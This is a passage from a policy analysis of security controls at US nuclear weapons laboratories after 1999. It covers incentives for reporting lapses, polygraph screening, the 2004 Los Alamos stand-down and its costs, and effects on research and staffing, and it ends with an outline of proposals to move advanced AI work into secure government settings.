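The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a worker has made an honest mistake that nobody else has noticed. The worker can report it and receive a penalty R, or hide it. Overseers discover a hidden lapse with probability p, and the penalty for concealment is then H. A worker who cares only about penalties will report the lapse if

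R < p × H.

Suppose a hidden lapse has a 30% chance of being discovered, and the penalty if it is discovered is 10 units. The expected penalty for hiding the lapse is then 3 units, so reporting it is the better choice if the penalty for reporting is 2 units, but not if it is 8.

Suppose workers at a laboratory have 100 such lapses a year. The last row of the table covers the case where a harsh policy makes people more careful and prevents 20 of them.

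| Policy | R | Do workers report? | Actual lapses | Recorded lapses | Lapses unknown to overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | Yes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Harsh, with no effect on care | 8 | No | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Harsh, with workers more careful | 8 | No | 80 | 24 | 56 |

When the policy changes from mild to harsh, recorded lapses fall by 70 percent even if workers make just as many mistakes. An official who looked only at the records would think the policy was a great success. When an office encourages reporting, as Albuquerque reportedly did, the records show more lapses, though security may be no worse. In January 2000, DOE was developing measures to show whether its security was improving, and any measure based on reported incidents would have had this flaw.

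The harsh policy isn't obviously wrong. In the third row, it prevents 20 lapses, but 56 of the remaining 80 go unreported. Preventing 20 may be worth more than knowing about the rest if most lapses do their damage at once, but knowing about them is worth more if the damage grows while a disk is missing or a computer port stays open.

Severe penalties alone do not discourage reporting in this model. If the laboratory raises R to 8 but also raises H to 40, the expected penalty for hiding a lapse is 12, so workers still report. Workers have less reason to report when the two penalties are close together, because an employee who expects to be fired either way is better off hiding a lapse unless discovery is certain.

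More frequent checks also help, because they raise p. With R at 8 and H at 10, reporting is the better choice for the person responsible once p is above 0.8. Richardson's reforms included random audits of computer users, so they may have strengthened one reason to report while weakening another. But overseers often learn of a lapse from that person's colleagues, and if fear silences them too, p falls. At a p of 0.15, even the mild penalty of 2 makes staying silent the better choice.

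Real employees care about more than penalties. Many at Los Alamos were patriotic and would have reported a lapse even if it hurt them somewhat. Others had lapses they didn't know about. A spy would not report at any value of R, so the model applies only to honest mistakes.

### Leniency had also failed

Richardson had good reason to want tougher penalties. DOE had seldom punished anyone for ignoring security rules, even though serious weaknesses had gone uncorrected. The January 2000 progress report acknowledged that DOE had not emphasized individual accountability, which it linked to a decline in security awareness.

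NASA, which Rudman's panel had praised for its security, later had a similar problem. In 2014 Richard Thornburgh testified to Congress about a review of security incidents involving foreign nationals at NASA's research centers. According to the summary of his testimony in AmericaSpace's *NASA Security Matters* (2014), violations had few if any consequences, whether deliberate or not, and staff had concluded that "mandatory compliance" meant little.

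In the model, the old system had a low R but also a low p × H. Employees had little to fear from either reporting a lapse or hiding it, so reporting was extra work with no reward. Going back to that system would not have solved the problem Baker and Hamilton described.

An alternative is to excuse or lightly punish people who promptly admit an honest mistake, while keeping heavy penalties for those who hide one. An employee at the August sessions suggested this for the hard drives, proposing an amnesty with a reasonable administrative punishment in exchange for the truth.

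American aviation has had a rule of this kind since the 1970s. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can report it to a confidential program that NASA runs. If the pilot reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license, even if it learns of the violation in some other way. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. The program is good evidence that a regulator can forgive prompt admissions without giving up punishment. It is weaker evidence that forgiveness prevents accidents, because flying also became safer for many other reasons.

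The rule would be harder to apply at a weapons laboratory. An airline can warn other pilots about a confusing runway, but nobody can retrieve a warhead design once a foreign government has it. A spy might also report a staged mistake as cover for a theft, so investigators would still have to examine each report. DOE could promise not to suspend employees, but those who were paying for lawyers in 2000 needed a promise that the Justice Department would not prosecute them, which DOE could not give.

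Such a rule also doesn't protect employees who are punished for reporting other people's failures. The watchdog group POGO described DOE whistleblowers who lost their jobs, contracts or security duties after objecting to weak protection at nuclear sites. DOE suspended one employee's clearance after he faxed two unclassified inspector general reports to newspapers. POGO campaigns for whistleblowers, and a handful of cases can't show how common retaliation was. But an employee who knows of even one or two cases may be less willing to speak up.

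Richardson called Baker and Hamilton's report "constructive and positive" on the day it came out. In the Department of Energy's *Statement by Secretary Richardson* (2000), he agreed that the laboratories needed better morale and promised specific measures within 45 days, but he did not mention zero tolerance. In October he accepted recommendations for improving security at the laboratories, according to NNSA's *Press Releases*. The zero-tolerance policy seems to have survived in some form, since in 2002 the Commission on Science and Security, led by John Hamre, was still asking the department to leave "room for reasoned judgment" in applying it.

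### Polygraph screening

DOE and Congress also used the polygraph, or lie detector, to try to make it harder for employees to keep secrets from their overseers. The machine records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. The examiner then judges whether the person reacted more strongly to the important questions than to the comparison questions. A reaction may come from a liar's fear of being caught or an honest person's fear of not being believed.

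DOE had long used polygraphs to investigate particular incidents, whereas screening tests people who aren't suspected of anything specific. An employee who is asked "Did you take the file home yesterday?" can give a clear answer, but a physicist who once said slightly too much at a conference may not know how to answer when asked whether they have ever revealed classified information.

In a 1998 directive on counterintelligence, President Clinton told DOE to consider screening people with access to highly sensitive information. The number of employees the screening program covered then changed repeatedly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

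| Date | Decision | Employees covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | DOE begins its first polygraph screening | About 800 |
| August 1999 | DOE proposes to include more contractor staff | 3,000 |
| Autumn 1999 | Congress makes screening compulsory and expands it | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | Richardson announces that DOE needs to test far fewer people | 800 |
| October 2000 | Congress expands the program again | Potentially more than 20,000, by a later DOE estimate |
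| September 2003 | DOE's deputy secretary recommends cutting it back | About 4,500 |
| October 2006 | DOE ends general screening | 2,000 to 2,500 tests expected in 2006–2007 |

Laboratory staff objected to polygraph tests from the start. An employee group at Livermore collected 466 electronic signatures on a petition, according to Route Fifty's *Energy labs tighten up* (2000). Alan Zelicoff, a senior scientist at Sandia, said the tests made employees feel like "widgets" (Government Executive, *Agencies, employees spar over lie detector tests*, 2000). Hoffman (2000) reported in *Polygraph Bill Raises Concerns* that several scientists had given up weapons work at Los Alamos in 1999. Someone at Sandia joked that "the flogging continues until morale improves" after Congress proposed more testing.

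The most careful objection to the polygraph came from a group of Sandia's senior scientists and engineers, in *Polygraphs and Security* (1999). They imagined testing 5,000 employees, 50 of them disloyal, with a polygraph that was right 90 percent of the time. It would catch 45 of the disloyal employees but also flag 495 loyal ones, so 91.7 percent of the people who failed would be innocent. Assuming that one employee in a hundred was disloyal made the test look better than it was. If one in a thousand were disloyal, about 99 percent of those who failed would be innocent.

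DOE expected only about 2 percent of employees to fail the polygraph. The Sandia group pointed out that examiners could keep the failure rate that low only by making the test less sensitive, which would let more spies pass. The group also cited Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who passed polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

Supporters of polygraph screening reasonably argued that a person may confess something during the interview even if the chart shows nothing useful. Lee, for example, lost his access to secrets because of what he admitted during his test. A panel set up by the House intelligence committee in 2000 accepted that polygraph results were not definitive but considered the test an essential part of a wider counterintelligence program. It thought many laboratory scientists were hostile to the test because they were used to precise and reliable methods, although it also found some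 of the hostility irrational.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

In November 2000, DOE asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence on polygraph testing. The National Academies released the resulting study in October 2002 and announced it in *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002). The study is usually cited by its later publication date, as the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

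The study's committee used 57 studies to estimate the polygraph's accuracy. All of them involved specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and most of the relevant research was rather low in quality. The committee concluded that for people not trained to beat the test, polygraphs could distinguish lies from truth about specific incidents at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". It thought they were almost certainly less accurate for screening, where the questions are vaguer.

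The committee then worked through an example with 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. It assumed the polygraph had an accuracy score of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The committee expected a real screening test to be less accurate. An examiner can choose how strong a reaction counts as a failure, so the committee calculated results for a sensitive setting and a lenient one.

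| Result | Sensitive setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the sensitive setting, 1,606 people fail, and only about one in 200 of them is a spy. DOE would have to investigate nearly a sixth of its staff to find eight spies, and would still miss two. With the lenient setting, only 41 people fail and about one in 20 is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. The lenient setting is right about more than 99.5 percent of employees, but DOE would be right about 99.9 percent if it tested nobody and assumed that everyone was loyal.

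Because spies are rare, even a small error rate among 9,990 loyal people produces many more false alarms than there are spies. Doctors have a similar problem when screening for a rare disease, but they can often give everyone who tests positive a second, more accurate test. The committee found no such test for lying. It also warned that spies might learn to control their reactions, which would make the real results worse than those in the table.

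The committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It accepted that screening might still deter some spies and produce confessions, as long as people believed polygraphs worked. In the terms of the reporting model, a polygraph can raise an employee's estimate of p even if it hardly changes the true value. This effect was probably weaker at the laboratories than elsewhere, since many of their physicists and engineers had read criticisms of polygraphs. A false alarm during screening could also damage the career of an employee who had nothing to report.

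### What DOE does now

DOE was slow to follow the study's advice. In April 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed keeping the existing polygraph program, citing the war in Iraq and the wider fight against terrorism. Most public comments were critical, and managers at the weapons laboratories worried about morale and recruitment. DOE reversed its position in stages, and its *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) ended general screening without specific cause. It kept some polygraph testing, partly because it thought a 2001 law required it. The Hamre commission had also advised using polygraphs mainly for investigations and only sparingly for screening.

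The main features of that rule were still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations. People in the most sensitive positions must have a counterintelligence evaluation before they receive access and at least every five years afterwards. This is mainly a review of their security files and other information that DOE holds. The department may add a polygraph test in these circumstances:

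- The evaluation turns up signs of hidden foreign contacts or other hostile foreign activity.
- The employee is going to work with another agency that requires a test.
- A random draw selects the employee.
- DOE is investigating a specific incident with a possible foreign connection.

An employee who refuses a polygraph test in an incident investigation normally loses access to the most sensitive material and has their clearance reviewed. The 2006 rule still banned punishing anyone or denying them access solely because of a polygraph result. DOE kept random tests because the study had suggested that unpredictable testing probably deters people better than testing at fixed intervals.

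The mandatory evaluations cover people who regularly use Top Secret information, along with those in intelligence work and certain special programs. Lee's archives and the emergency team's hard drives were labeled no higher than Secret, so access to files like those would not automatically put someone in this group today. Managers can add positions if they judge the risk high enough, and the random draw includes administrators of classified computer systems.

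## Whether tighter controls harmed the science

After 1999, scientists at the weapons laboratories complained that polygraph tests, new rules and constant inquiries were ruining their research. They meant variously that the controls took time from research, drove good people away, or stopped those who stayed from learning what their colleagues knew. Defenders of tighter controls answered that a well-managed laboratory could protect its secrets and still do excellent work. Each side argued mostly from anecdotes and reputation. The best figures come from 2004, when Los Alamos stopped nearly all of its work for weeks and some of it for months.

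### Two disks that never existed

On July 7, 2004, Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing the required eye protection. Laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. On July 15 the director halted all work with removable classified media, such as disks and portable drives. The next day he ordered a stand-down of almost all other work.

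Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), the laboratory's inventory listed numbers for two disks that nobody had made, and the employees responsible falsified the records to hide the mistake. The false alarm was still worrying because people who falsify an inventory to hide a clerical error might do the same to hide a real loss.

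Security was only part of the reason for closing the laboratory. Los Alamos had recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal year 2002. That March a crane had hit an overhead power line and nearly killed the workers nearby. Security therefore accounts for only part of the cost of the stand-down.

Managers from the laboratory and NNSA's local office divided the work into 384 activities and gave each a risk level.

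| Risk level | Examples | Activities | When they resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | Office work, unclassified computing | 341 | By August 18, 2004 |
| 2 (moderate) | Light laboratory work | 25 | By mid-December 2004 |
| 3 (high) | Nuclear materials, removable classified media | 18 | Mostly between October 2004 and February 2005 |

During the stand-down, urgent work could continue under special supervision. One exemption let the laboratory ship a nuclear fuel assembly to France. Officials said this avoided a delay of several years and $1 billion in extra costs. Some of the exempted work, such as explosive tests for weapons programs, did not return to normal until the stand-down officially ended in May 2005.

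Each team had to look for its own weaknesses before restarting work. The teams found 430 safety and security problems that they had to fix first, and another 3,047 that could wait. These findings suggest that the reviews were not a waste of time, although the count mixes safety with security and treats minor problems the same as serious ones.

The laboratory also cut its stock of removable classified media from more than 80,000 pieces in late 2003 to about 35,000 when the stand-down began and 20,000 by March 2005. Those 20,000 were kept in 20 central libraries run by security specialists. This was an improvement, because there were fewer disks to lose and staff kept count of the rest. But it did nothing about unregistered devices like the thumb drive that police found in 2006.

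### What the stand-down cost

Los Alamos estimated that the stand-down cost $121 million, and NNSA estimated that it cost no more than $370 million. GAO endorsed neither figure, because the laboratory had never recorded how much time its employees spent on the stand-down.

GAO illustrated the difference with a hypothetical unit whose daily labor costs are $10,000. Its staff spend 40 percent of their time on low-risk work, 50 percent on moderate-risk work and 10 percent on high-risk work.

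| Stage | Los Alamos method | NNSA method |
|---|---|---|
| All work halted | $10,000 a day | $10,000 a day |
| Low-risk work resumes | $6,000 a day | $10,000 a day |
| Moderate-risk work resumes | $1,000 a day | $10,000 a day |
| All work resumes | $0 | $0 |

NNSA's method counts everybody in the unit as idle until the last high-risk activity restarts, which could be months after most people are back at work. NNSA officials admitted that this overstated the cost, but they used it because they could not check the laboratory's estimates of who had been doing what. When they asked Los Alamos to reconstruct its time records from October 2004, the laboratory replied that this would take more than 16,000 hours and cost about $1.6 million.

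The laboratory's figure was too low for a different reason. It left out most administrative and other support costs, which would have raised the total to about $155 million. It also left out some of the time people spent restarting work, including four months or more for each of the 15 members of a review board. Neither estimate included the cost of fixing the 3,047 less urgent problems, though NNSA officials thought their figure was high enough to cover this.

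Los Alamos spent about $2 billion in fiscal year 2004, so the two estimates come to roughly 6 and 18 percent of a year's budget. The true cost was probably between them. Some scientists who could not do experiments wrote papers, planned future work or caught up on projects they had put off, so not all of this money paid for idle time.

A narrower halt at DOE's other sites cost much less. On July 23, 2004, DOE ordered them to stop work with the more sensitive kinds of removable media until they had accounted for every piece. Almost all resumed within six weeks, and together they reported costs of $13.2 million, based mostly on estimates. Unlike Los Alamos, these sites did not also have a run of accidents to deal with. But checking for missing disks alone would not have required taking thousands of people off their ordinary work.

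In March 2006 NNSA told its contractors to record the costs of any future stand-down separately, as GAO had recommended.

### What the stand-down delayed

The stand-down held up work at Los Alamos and at other sites that depended on it.

| Work | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Refurbished W76 warhead | Design review three months late; production date of September 2007 unchanged |
| Plutonium cores for the W88 warhead | One key test at least six months late; 2007 deadlines unchanged |
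| X-ray facility for test implosions | Completion moved from September 2007 to March 2008 |
| Weapons experiments | 10 of 28 main milestones for fiscal year 2004 delayed |
| Weapons simulations | 3 of 13 milestones for fiscal year 2004 missed |
| Neutron generators at Sandia | 300 not built, at $75,000 each |
| Plant design for disposing of surplus plutonium | $14 million in extra costs; demonstration up to 18 months late |
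| High-strength magnets for visiting researchers | At least 135 days of magnet time lost |

Some smaller consequences were harder to measure. Los Alamos canceled a course for international nuclear inspectors, and some of them went into the field without the training. The Air Force learned of a faulty part in its satellite sensors but could not discuss it with the Los Alamos engineers who had built the sensors.

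Even so, GAO found that the weapons program had changed only one major delivery date, apparently the one for the X-ray facility. By the end of fiscal year 2005, almost all programs had recovered from the delays. This is the best evidence against the claim that the stand-down did lasting damage.

It comes mainly from program managers at Los Alamos and NNSA, who had good reason to reassure Congress and the military. Navy officials confirmed that they expected their warheads on time. But managers had kept to the schedule by dropping less important tests, working overtime and leaving scientists less time to analyze results. The managers told GAO that if a test produced a surprise, they would find it hard to change a design without missing a deadline. No such surprise had appeared by late 2005, though scientists with less time to study the data might be less likely to notice one.

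Longer-term research gave way to the deadlines. The head of simulation at Los Alamos said that meeting the near-term dates had put later work at risk, including a method for measuring the uncertainty in the laboratory's weapons predictions. Research in chemistry, energy and the environment seemed to suffer least, but individual scientists ran much of it without firm schedules, so delays would not have shown up as missed milestones.

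The record is therefore fairly strong evidence that sudden, laboratory-wide halts cost a great deal and disrupt research for months. It is much weaker evidence about how much passwords, locked rooms and need-to-know rules burden everyday work. The Los Alamos halt also did not clearly change people's habits. In June 2005, a month after it ended, two employees there inhaled fumes while mixing acids. One of them waited seven weeks to tell management, despite having been in the hospital.

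### The boycott

Controls could do more lasting harm by driving scientists away. Many Asian American employees felt the investigation of Wen Ho Lee had put them all under suspicion. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Scare Taints Labs' Atmosphere, Asian Americans Say* quoted Raymond Ng, an engineer at Sandia, describing "a lot of fear and concern." In an article reposted by the Federation of American Scientists (2001), Aaron Lai, a Taiwanese-born climate researcher at Los Alamos, said Asian staff would agree there had been "very strong discrimination" in those years. But Lai also thought the laboratory's procedures for granting clearances to Asian scientists had recently improved.

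In March 2000 the activist Ling-chi Wang launched a boycott of the laboratories, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). Democracy Now!'s *Downloading While Asian* reported that two scholarly groups, the Association for Asian American Studies and Asian Pacific Americans in Higher Education, urged Asian American scientists not to work there. The laboratories offered changes in hiring and promotion in return for an end to the boycott, according to CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs*.

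Some evidence suggests that scientists did stay away. Salon's *Secret costs* (2000) cited a New York Times report that fewer Asian and Asian American scientists were applying for and accepting jobs at Los Alamos. In a book passage posted by Seton Hall University, the writer Iris Chang said that before the Lee case, about half of the ten finalists for the laboratory's top postdoctoral fellowships would have been ethnic Chinese, but that in February 2000 not one Chinese graduate student applied.

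If Chang's figure is right, the boycott that Wang announced in March can't explain it. The Lee case itself, or the informal warnings that Chang says scientists gave one another, would have had to deter applicants. One round of applications for a few fellowships is also a small sample. Still, the laboratories could not easily replace these people. In another passage posted by Seton Hall University, Chang reported that Los Alamos received 24 applications for a postdoctoral job in nuclear materials that it advertised in 1999, none from an American.

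Figures for the whole staff show no exodus. In GAO's *DOE Weapons Laboratories* (2002), charts put the Asian share of managers and professionals at these approximate levels:

| Laboratory | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 2% | 4% |
| Sandia | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Lawrence Livermore | 7.5% | 8.2% |

GAO also compared managers and professionals of similar age, education, job and length of service, and found no significant difference between Asian employees and white men in how likely they were to leave from fiscal year 1998 to 2000. But it lacked good enough data to make the same comparison for hiring, which a boycott would mainly affect, and its figures stop just as the boycott was starting. The figures make a mass departure of Asian scientists before late 2000 unlikely, but they could easily fail to show a later fall in applications.

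The same study found that some groups of Asian employees earned less than comparable white men, though Asian men at Los Alamos and Sandia did not. Wang said the study supported the boycott's complaints. A Los Alamos spokesman told the Berkeley Daily Planet that the auditors had been comparing "apples and oranges and making exceptions for strawberries".

### Did other scientists leave?

In February 2005 GAO examined the eight weapons sites' "critically skilled" workers, the roughly 10,200 scientists, engineers and technicians whose skills the weapons program could not easily find elsewhere. From fiscal year 2000 to 2003, an average of 3.92 percent left or retired each year, and in 2003 only 2 percent of the jobs became vacant. Sandia hired 866 such workers and lost 438. Nearly all of the 20 program managers GAO interviewed thought they had the people they needed.

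These figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse of the workforce, but they are incomplete. Los Alamos had no usable data on departures for fiscal years 2000 and 2001, and Livermore had none for 2000. The average therefore leaves out Los Alamos, the laboratory at the center of the scandals, during the two years when angry employees were most likely to quit.

Los Alamos hired only 0.79 new critically skilled workers for each one who left, while Sandia hired almost two. The low ratio is weak evidence about whether outsiders wanted to work at Los Alamos, because the laboratory usually filled these jobs by training people it already employed. In fiscal year 2003 it filled 550 of 631 positions this way.

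Even complete figures on departures would not isolate the effect of security, because people also had other reasons to leave or stay. The wildfire of May 2000 burned the homes of hundreds of families in Los Alamos. Private companies were then offering computer scientists very good salaries, and the technology crash that followed probably kept some people at the laboratories who would otherwise have left. Older employees were reaching retirement age. Before the University of California lost sole control of Los Alamos in 2006, many of them worried about their pensions, which gave them a reason to retire early.

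GAO did document one direct harm from security. New employees were waiting one to two years for their clearances, and until they got them they could not do the jobs they were hired for. Most sites gave them unclassified projects in the meantime. Critically skilled workers usually need another two or three years of on-the-job training, so a slow clearance could mean that no successor was ready when a weapons expert retired. Managers responded by hiring people well before they needed them.

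GAO found that from fiscal year 2018 to 2022, annual turnover among NNSA's contractor staff was comparable to turnover in government, apart from a rise during the pandemic. That is reassuring about retention, but it doesn't show whether the best applicants went elsewhere. A laboratory could fill every post and still do worse science if it had fewer strong candidates to choose from.

### The Hamre commission

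In 2002, the Commission on Science and Security made the most detailed official argument that badly designed controls endangered the science. Energy Secretary Richardson had set it up in October 2000, after the hard-drive affair, and chosen John Hamre to lead it. Its 19 members included former CIA director William Webster and the physicist Burton Richter (American Institute of Physics, *Recommendations For Improving Security at DOE Labs*, 2002). The commission looked at all of DOE's laboratories, most of which do no classified work.

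The Commission on Science and Security found five basic problems:

- DOE had so many layers of management that it was hard to hold anyone accountable.
- Scientists no longer worked well with security and counterintelligence staff.
- DOE had no system for deciding which assets carried the greatest risk and protecting those first.
- It had spent far too little on modern security tools and still relied on paper and manual checks.
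- It gave computer security too low a priority.

The commission concluded that DOE's policies "risk undermining its security and compromising its science". It based this warning largely on interviews and visits, and did not measure any loss of research. It also believed that DOE could have more of both security and science, but that view was partly in its instructions, since Richardson's successor, Spencer Abraham, had asked it to reject the idea that more security must mean worse science.

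*Science and Security at Risk*, Hamre's article in Issues in Science and Technology, described how trust had broken down between security officers and scientists. Security officers thought scientists did not take the threats seriously, so they wrote detailed rules. Scientists thought the rules were meant to prove compliance rather than to protect secrets. According to Hamre, morale fell furthest at the weapons laboratories, but DOE had also imposed the new measures on laboratories with very different security needs.

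Hamre proposed risk-based security, which matches protection to the harm a loss would cause. He pictured DOE's secret work as a few small islands in an ocean of open research. A department that tries to guard all of its research will protect the secret work badly.

The number of people a security check covers affects how much time it takes from research. Suppose a new check takes ten minutes a day from each of a laboratory's 5,000 employees. With eight-hour days, that equals the working time of about 104 people. If the check applies only to the 200 employees who handle the most dangerous files, it takes the time of about four. If the other 4,800 have nothing worth stealing, including them loses the work of 100 people for almost no extra security.

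The difficulty is deciding what needs strict protection. A risk-based system that relied on the PARD label would have protected the files Lee copied as poorly as Los Alamos did. The commission wanted intelligence and law enforcement agencies to help set priorities, and it wanted risks assessed every year at each site.

The commission also wanted each laboratory's director to be both "chief scientist and chief security officer", controlling the money for security and answering for the results. It called a separate security budget run by someone else a flawed idea. Putting directors in charge would avoid the confusion that preceded the hard-drive affair. It would also let them weigh the cost of a security measure against its benefit, since the money would come from their own budgets.

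One objection is that directors may underfund security when money is tight, as DOE's programs had done before 1999. The commission's answer was rigorous oversight and strict accountability. That is sensible, but it relies on DOE to notice when a director is neglecting security, which the department had repeatedly failed to do.

The commission wanted the White House to reissue a directive from President Reagan that generally exempted fundamental research from security controls. It also wanted DOE to stop using the vague label "sensitive unclassified information". Hamre thought such labels could harm security. They also let cautious officials restrict work that contains no secrets, and researchers have little chance of appealing against an undefined category.

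Hamre's article reports that foreign students rose from 16 percent of total staff at the unclassified laboratories in 1996 to 19 percent in 2000. This counts against the idea that DOE had already closed itself off, but most of that period came before the crackdown, so the increase can't show the crackdown's effect.

By July 2002 DOE said it had begun to carry out 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations, according to AIP, but that doesn't show how many it completed. The 2004 stand-down went against the commission's advice in one important way. For the first few weeks, Los Alamos stopped both sensitive and open work, including 341 activities that its own managers then classed as low risk.

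### Micromanagement and morale

A decade later, two National Academies studies examined whether the laboratories were still doing good work. The first, *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2012), described a broken relationship in which NNSA had stopped trusting the laboratories, supervised them in excessive detail, and relied too heavily on formal procedures, even for research.

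The committee thought that safety and security at the laboratories had improved enough to no longer need special attention, and it wanted NNSA to look for ways to reduce their cost. Five months later, the break-in at Y-12 made Congress and NNSA much less willing to accept that security was good enough. Y-12 is a plant rather than a laboratory, so the break-in did not prove the committee wrong.

The second study, *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), examined the research itself. It found the work generally strong, and good enough for the laboratories to keep certifying the weapons without test explosions. It expressed more concern about the future, especially about aging facilities and the growing cost and difficulty of experiments.

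The two studies suggest that laboratory staff could be unhappy and overmanaged for years without an obvious fall in the quality of their research. But nobody can know how good the research would have been under lighter rules. Expert reviewers also can't assess an experiment that a scientist never proposed because the approvals would have taken too long.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson lived among Livermore's scientists in the late 1980s and wrote about them in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He found that secrecy restricted them but also bound them together, and that waiting for a clearance and then receiving it worked like an initiation. This helps to explain why scientists who had accepted secrecy for decades reacted so strongly after 1999. They were used to keeping secrets as trusted members of a group, and now the government was treating them as suspects.

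In July 2000 Gusterson told Salon that Congress and the administration were "pretty much wrecking the nuclear weapons program". He added that the laboratories had recorded fewer security violations that year than in earlier years. Security may have improved, or frightened employees may have reported fewer violations. By the National Academies' standards, at least, the program had not been wrecked by 2013.

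Joseph Masco, who did fieldwork around Los Alamos for *The Nuclear Borderlands* (2006), called the regime that followed the Lee case "hypersecurity" and described how its polygraphs and new rules spread suspicion among colleagues. Long fieldwork like this is good evidence of what the controls meant to the people who lived under them, and of how distrust might discourage scientists from talking to each other, but it is poor evidence of how much research the laboratories lost.

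### Measuring what secrecy does to invention

Economists have come closer to measuring the effect of restricting information, though in other settings. They look for cases where some information became available and similar information did not, for reasons that had little to do with its quality.

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams studied human genes that the company Celera sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Celera restricted the use of its data until the public project had sequenced the same genes, up to two years later. Williams compared these genes with others that had been public from the start and found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended, so even temporary restrictions may have lasting effects.

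Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger studied the opposite change, easier access to technical information, in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (2021). Before the internet, an inventor who wanted to read patents often had to travel to a library that held them. The US patent office opened more of these libraries between 1975 and 1997. After one opened, patenting in the area rose by 8 to 20 percent compared with similar areas.

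The closest parallel to weapons research comes from the Second World War, when the patent office put secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Daniel Gross found that inventors turned away from the affected subjects and that fewer later inventions built on the secret ones. The orders also succeeded in keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

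These studies are the strongest evidence that secrecy slows discovery in general, because they compare similar information with and without it, but it would be a mistake to apply their numbers to Los Alamos. Celera's customers and the patent libraries' readers were spread across the country, while the people best able to improve a warhead design mostly work at the weapons laboratories and already have clearances. Nobody was proposing to publish the designs. The studies also didn't measure the effect of restrictions like the reforms after 1999, which mainly made it harder for cleared people to move and share secrets among themselves.

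The findings of Williams and Gross are more relevant to the laboratories' open research. If a rule about foreign visitors or a vague label keeps an unclassified result from outsiders, the loss could resemble the ones they found. The Hamre commission believed that secret work had come to depend on open science, so restricting open research could eventually weaken secret work too.

### Was NASA a fair comparison?

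The best-known argument that tight security and good science could coexist came from Rudman's panel at the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which compared DOE with NASA and DARPA. Sidney Drell, a member of the panel, told senators that good science and good security were "not an either/or proposition", according to AIP's *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs* (1999). Drell accepted that the two were in tension but thought better management could balance them.

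Drell opposed isolating the weapons programs from outside scientists, and argued that countries that protected freedom of inquiry had done better than those that suppressed it. The panel also wanted the laboratories to keep hiring immigrants, so its position was closer to Hamre's than the harsh language of its report suggests.

The comparison between agencies was much less controlled than an experiment that gave similar laboratories different security systems and compared their research and losses. NASA, DARPA and DOE differed in almost everything, including the secrets they held and how hard foreign spies were trying to get them. The panel also judged security by known failures, and DOE had attracted far more auditors than most agencies. An agency can have a respectable record simply because few people have looked for problems.

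NASA's security record looked worse later. After security problems at its Ames and Langley research centers, Congress pressed the agency to commission an outside review of foreigners' access, according to AmericaSpace. The review, led by Richard Thornburgh, found lax enforcement, which he described to Congress in 2014. These problems make NASA weaker evidence that an agency can combine excellent science with tight security, although they came to light long after 1999 and so don't show that the panel was wrong about NASA at the time.

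The panel's account of DOE has a similar weakness. The panel praised the laboratories for superb science during two decades when, by its own description, their security was terrible. That record can't show whether good security would have harmed the science. The National Academies' 2013 study is better evidence for the panel's view, because the weapons laboratories were still doing strong research after more than ten years of tighter controls.

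## Proposals to move advanced AI work into secure government settings

Since 2024 several writers and a congressional commission have called for something like a Manhattan Project for AI. They want to stop foreign governments from stealing the most powerful models, and some also want elected officials to have authority over what those models do. People have used "Manhattan Project" to mean both a government takeover of the leading AI companies and a program that mainly funds them. By December 2026 Los Alamos was running OpenAI's models on one of its computers, and six AI companies had made voluntary safety promises to the White House, but the government had not announced any such project.

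### Four kinds of government involvement

The proposals and the existing programs involve four main arrangements. The table gives the usual form of each.

| Arrangement | Who owns the models | Who employs the researchers | What is secret | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-run project | The government, or a joint venture it controls | The government or a contractor | Weights, methods and most of the research | A federal agency, with Congress as a check |
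| Companies under government security rules | The companies | The companies | Weights and the most important methods | Company managers, with federal security inspectors |
| Company models at national laboratories | The companies | The laboratory's contractor employs the scientists who use them | Weights and any classified work done with them | DOE and the contractor |
| Public laboratory for testing or alignment | Mostly the companies, which give the laboratory access | The government or a contractor | Company secrets and dangerous test results | A federal agency or an independent board |

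The government could own the site and the models and hire a university or company to run the project, as it does at Los Alamos, rather than employ the researchers directly. But private investors have paid for today's AI models and expect a return, whereas the government paid for the atomic bomb from the start.

Government security rules would make an AI company more like a defense contractor. A company that builds fighter jets employs its own engineers, but they need clearances for secret work, and the government inspects how the company protects that work.

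Installing a company's model at a national laboratory is a much smaller step than moving the company's AI work there. The company's researchers, training methods and original weights stay where they were, so installing the model can't protect the company's secrets. It may also create a second copy of the weights that somebody has to guard.

A public laboratory could test companies' models, or use them to study alignment, without owning them. Britain's AI Security Institute works roughly this way. Its government staff test companies' models and publish much of their research.

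### The case for a national project

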